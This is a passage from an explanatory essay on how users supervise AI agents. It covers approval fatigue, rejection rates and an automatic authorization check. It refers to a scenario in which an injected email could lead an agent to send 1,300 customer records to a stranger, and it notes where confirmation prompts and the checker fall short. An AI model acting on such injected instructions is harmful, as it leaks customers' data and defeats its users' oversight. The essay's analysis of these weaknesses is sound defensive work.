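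Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they also had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and became less aware of the manipulation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that users often didn't know when their supervision of agents had lapsed.

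### Asking less often

These results could mean that people get too many requests, not that they are bad at judging them. A platform that asked only about rare, high-risk actions might get more careful answers. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions. They evidently read some plans before answering, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. The drop from 17 to 5 percent also suggests that the fiftieth request gets less attention than the first.

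But 17 percent is a poor result for people who have seen only a few requests. Yan's study also weakens this argument, because two groups that received fewer requests were no stricter than the people who had to approve everything. One group chose in advance, for each kind of action, whether the agent should always proceed, ask or never proceed. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8 percent of the excess actions they were asked about. In the other group, a model handled the actions that looked harmless and left ten for the user, who approved 46.1 percent of the excess ones.

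The comparison with the rule-setting group isn't quite fair. Its members saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", so the count leaves out those who had already forbidden the action. The session also lasted about 11 minutes, perhaps too short for fatigue to make much difference. The study doesn't show that fewer requests make people careless, but it also provides no evidence that fewer requests are enough.

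Rare confirmation requests should work better if the user can also easily see when an action is wrong. Suppose the platform automatically allows replies to the address in a customer's record and requires confirmation only for other recipients. Sam might then go a month without seeing a request. When one appears, it shows that the agent is about to send 1,300 customer records to a stranger, though Sam only wanted a summary. No study described here tested exactly this arrangement, but it removes routine approvals and gives him the facts that helped Hossain and colleagues' reviewers.

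Anthropic has gone further by replacing most confirmation requests with its automatic check by default, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The check uses another model to judge whether the user authorized the action. That model reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the tools' results, so Mallory's email doesn't reach it directly. Checking for the user's authorization makes sense when a programmer is working with their own access. When an agent runs on Dana's login, the check has the same flaw as asking Sam to confirm, because his request for the customer list would count as authorization.
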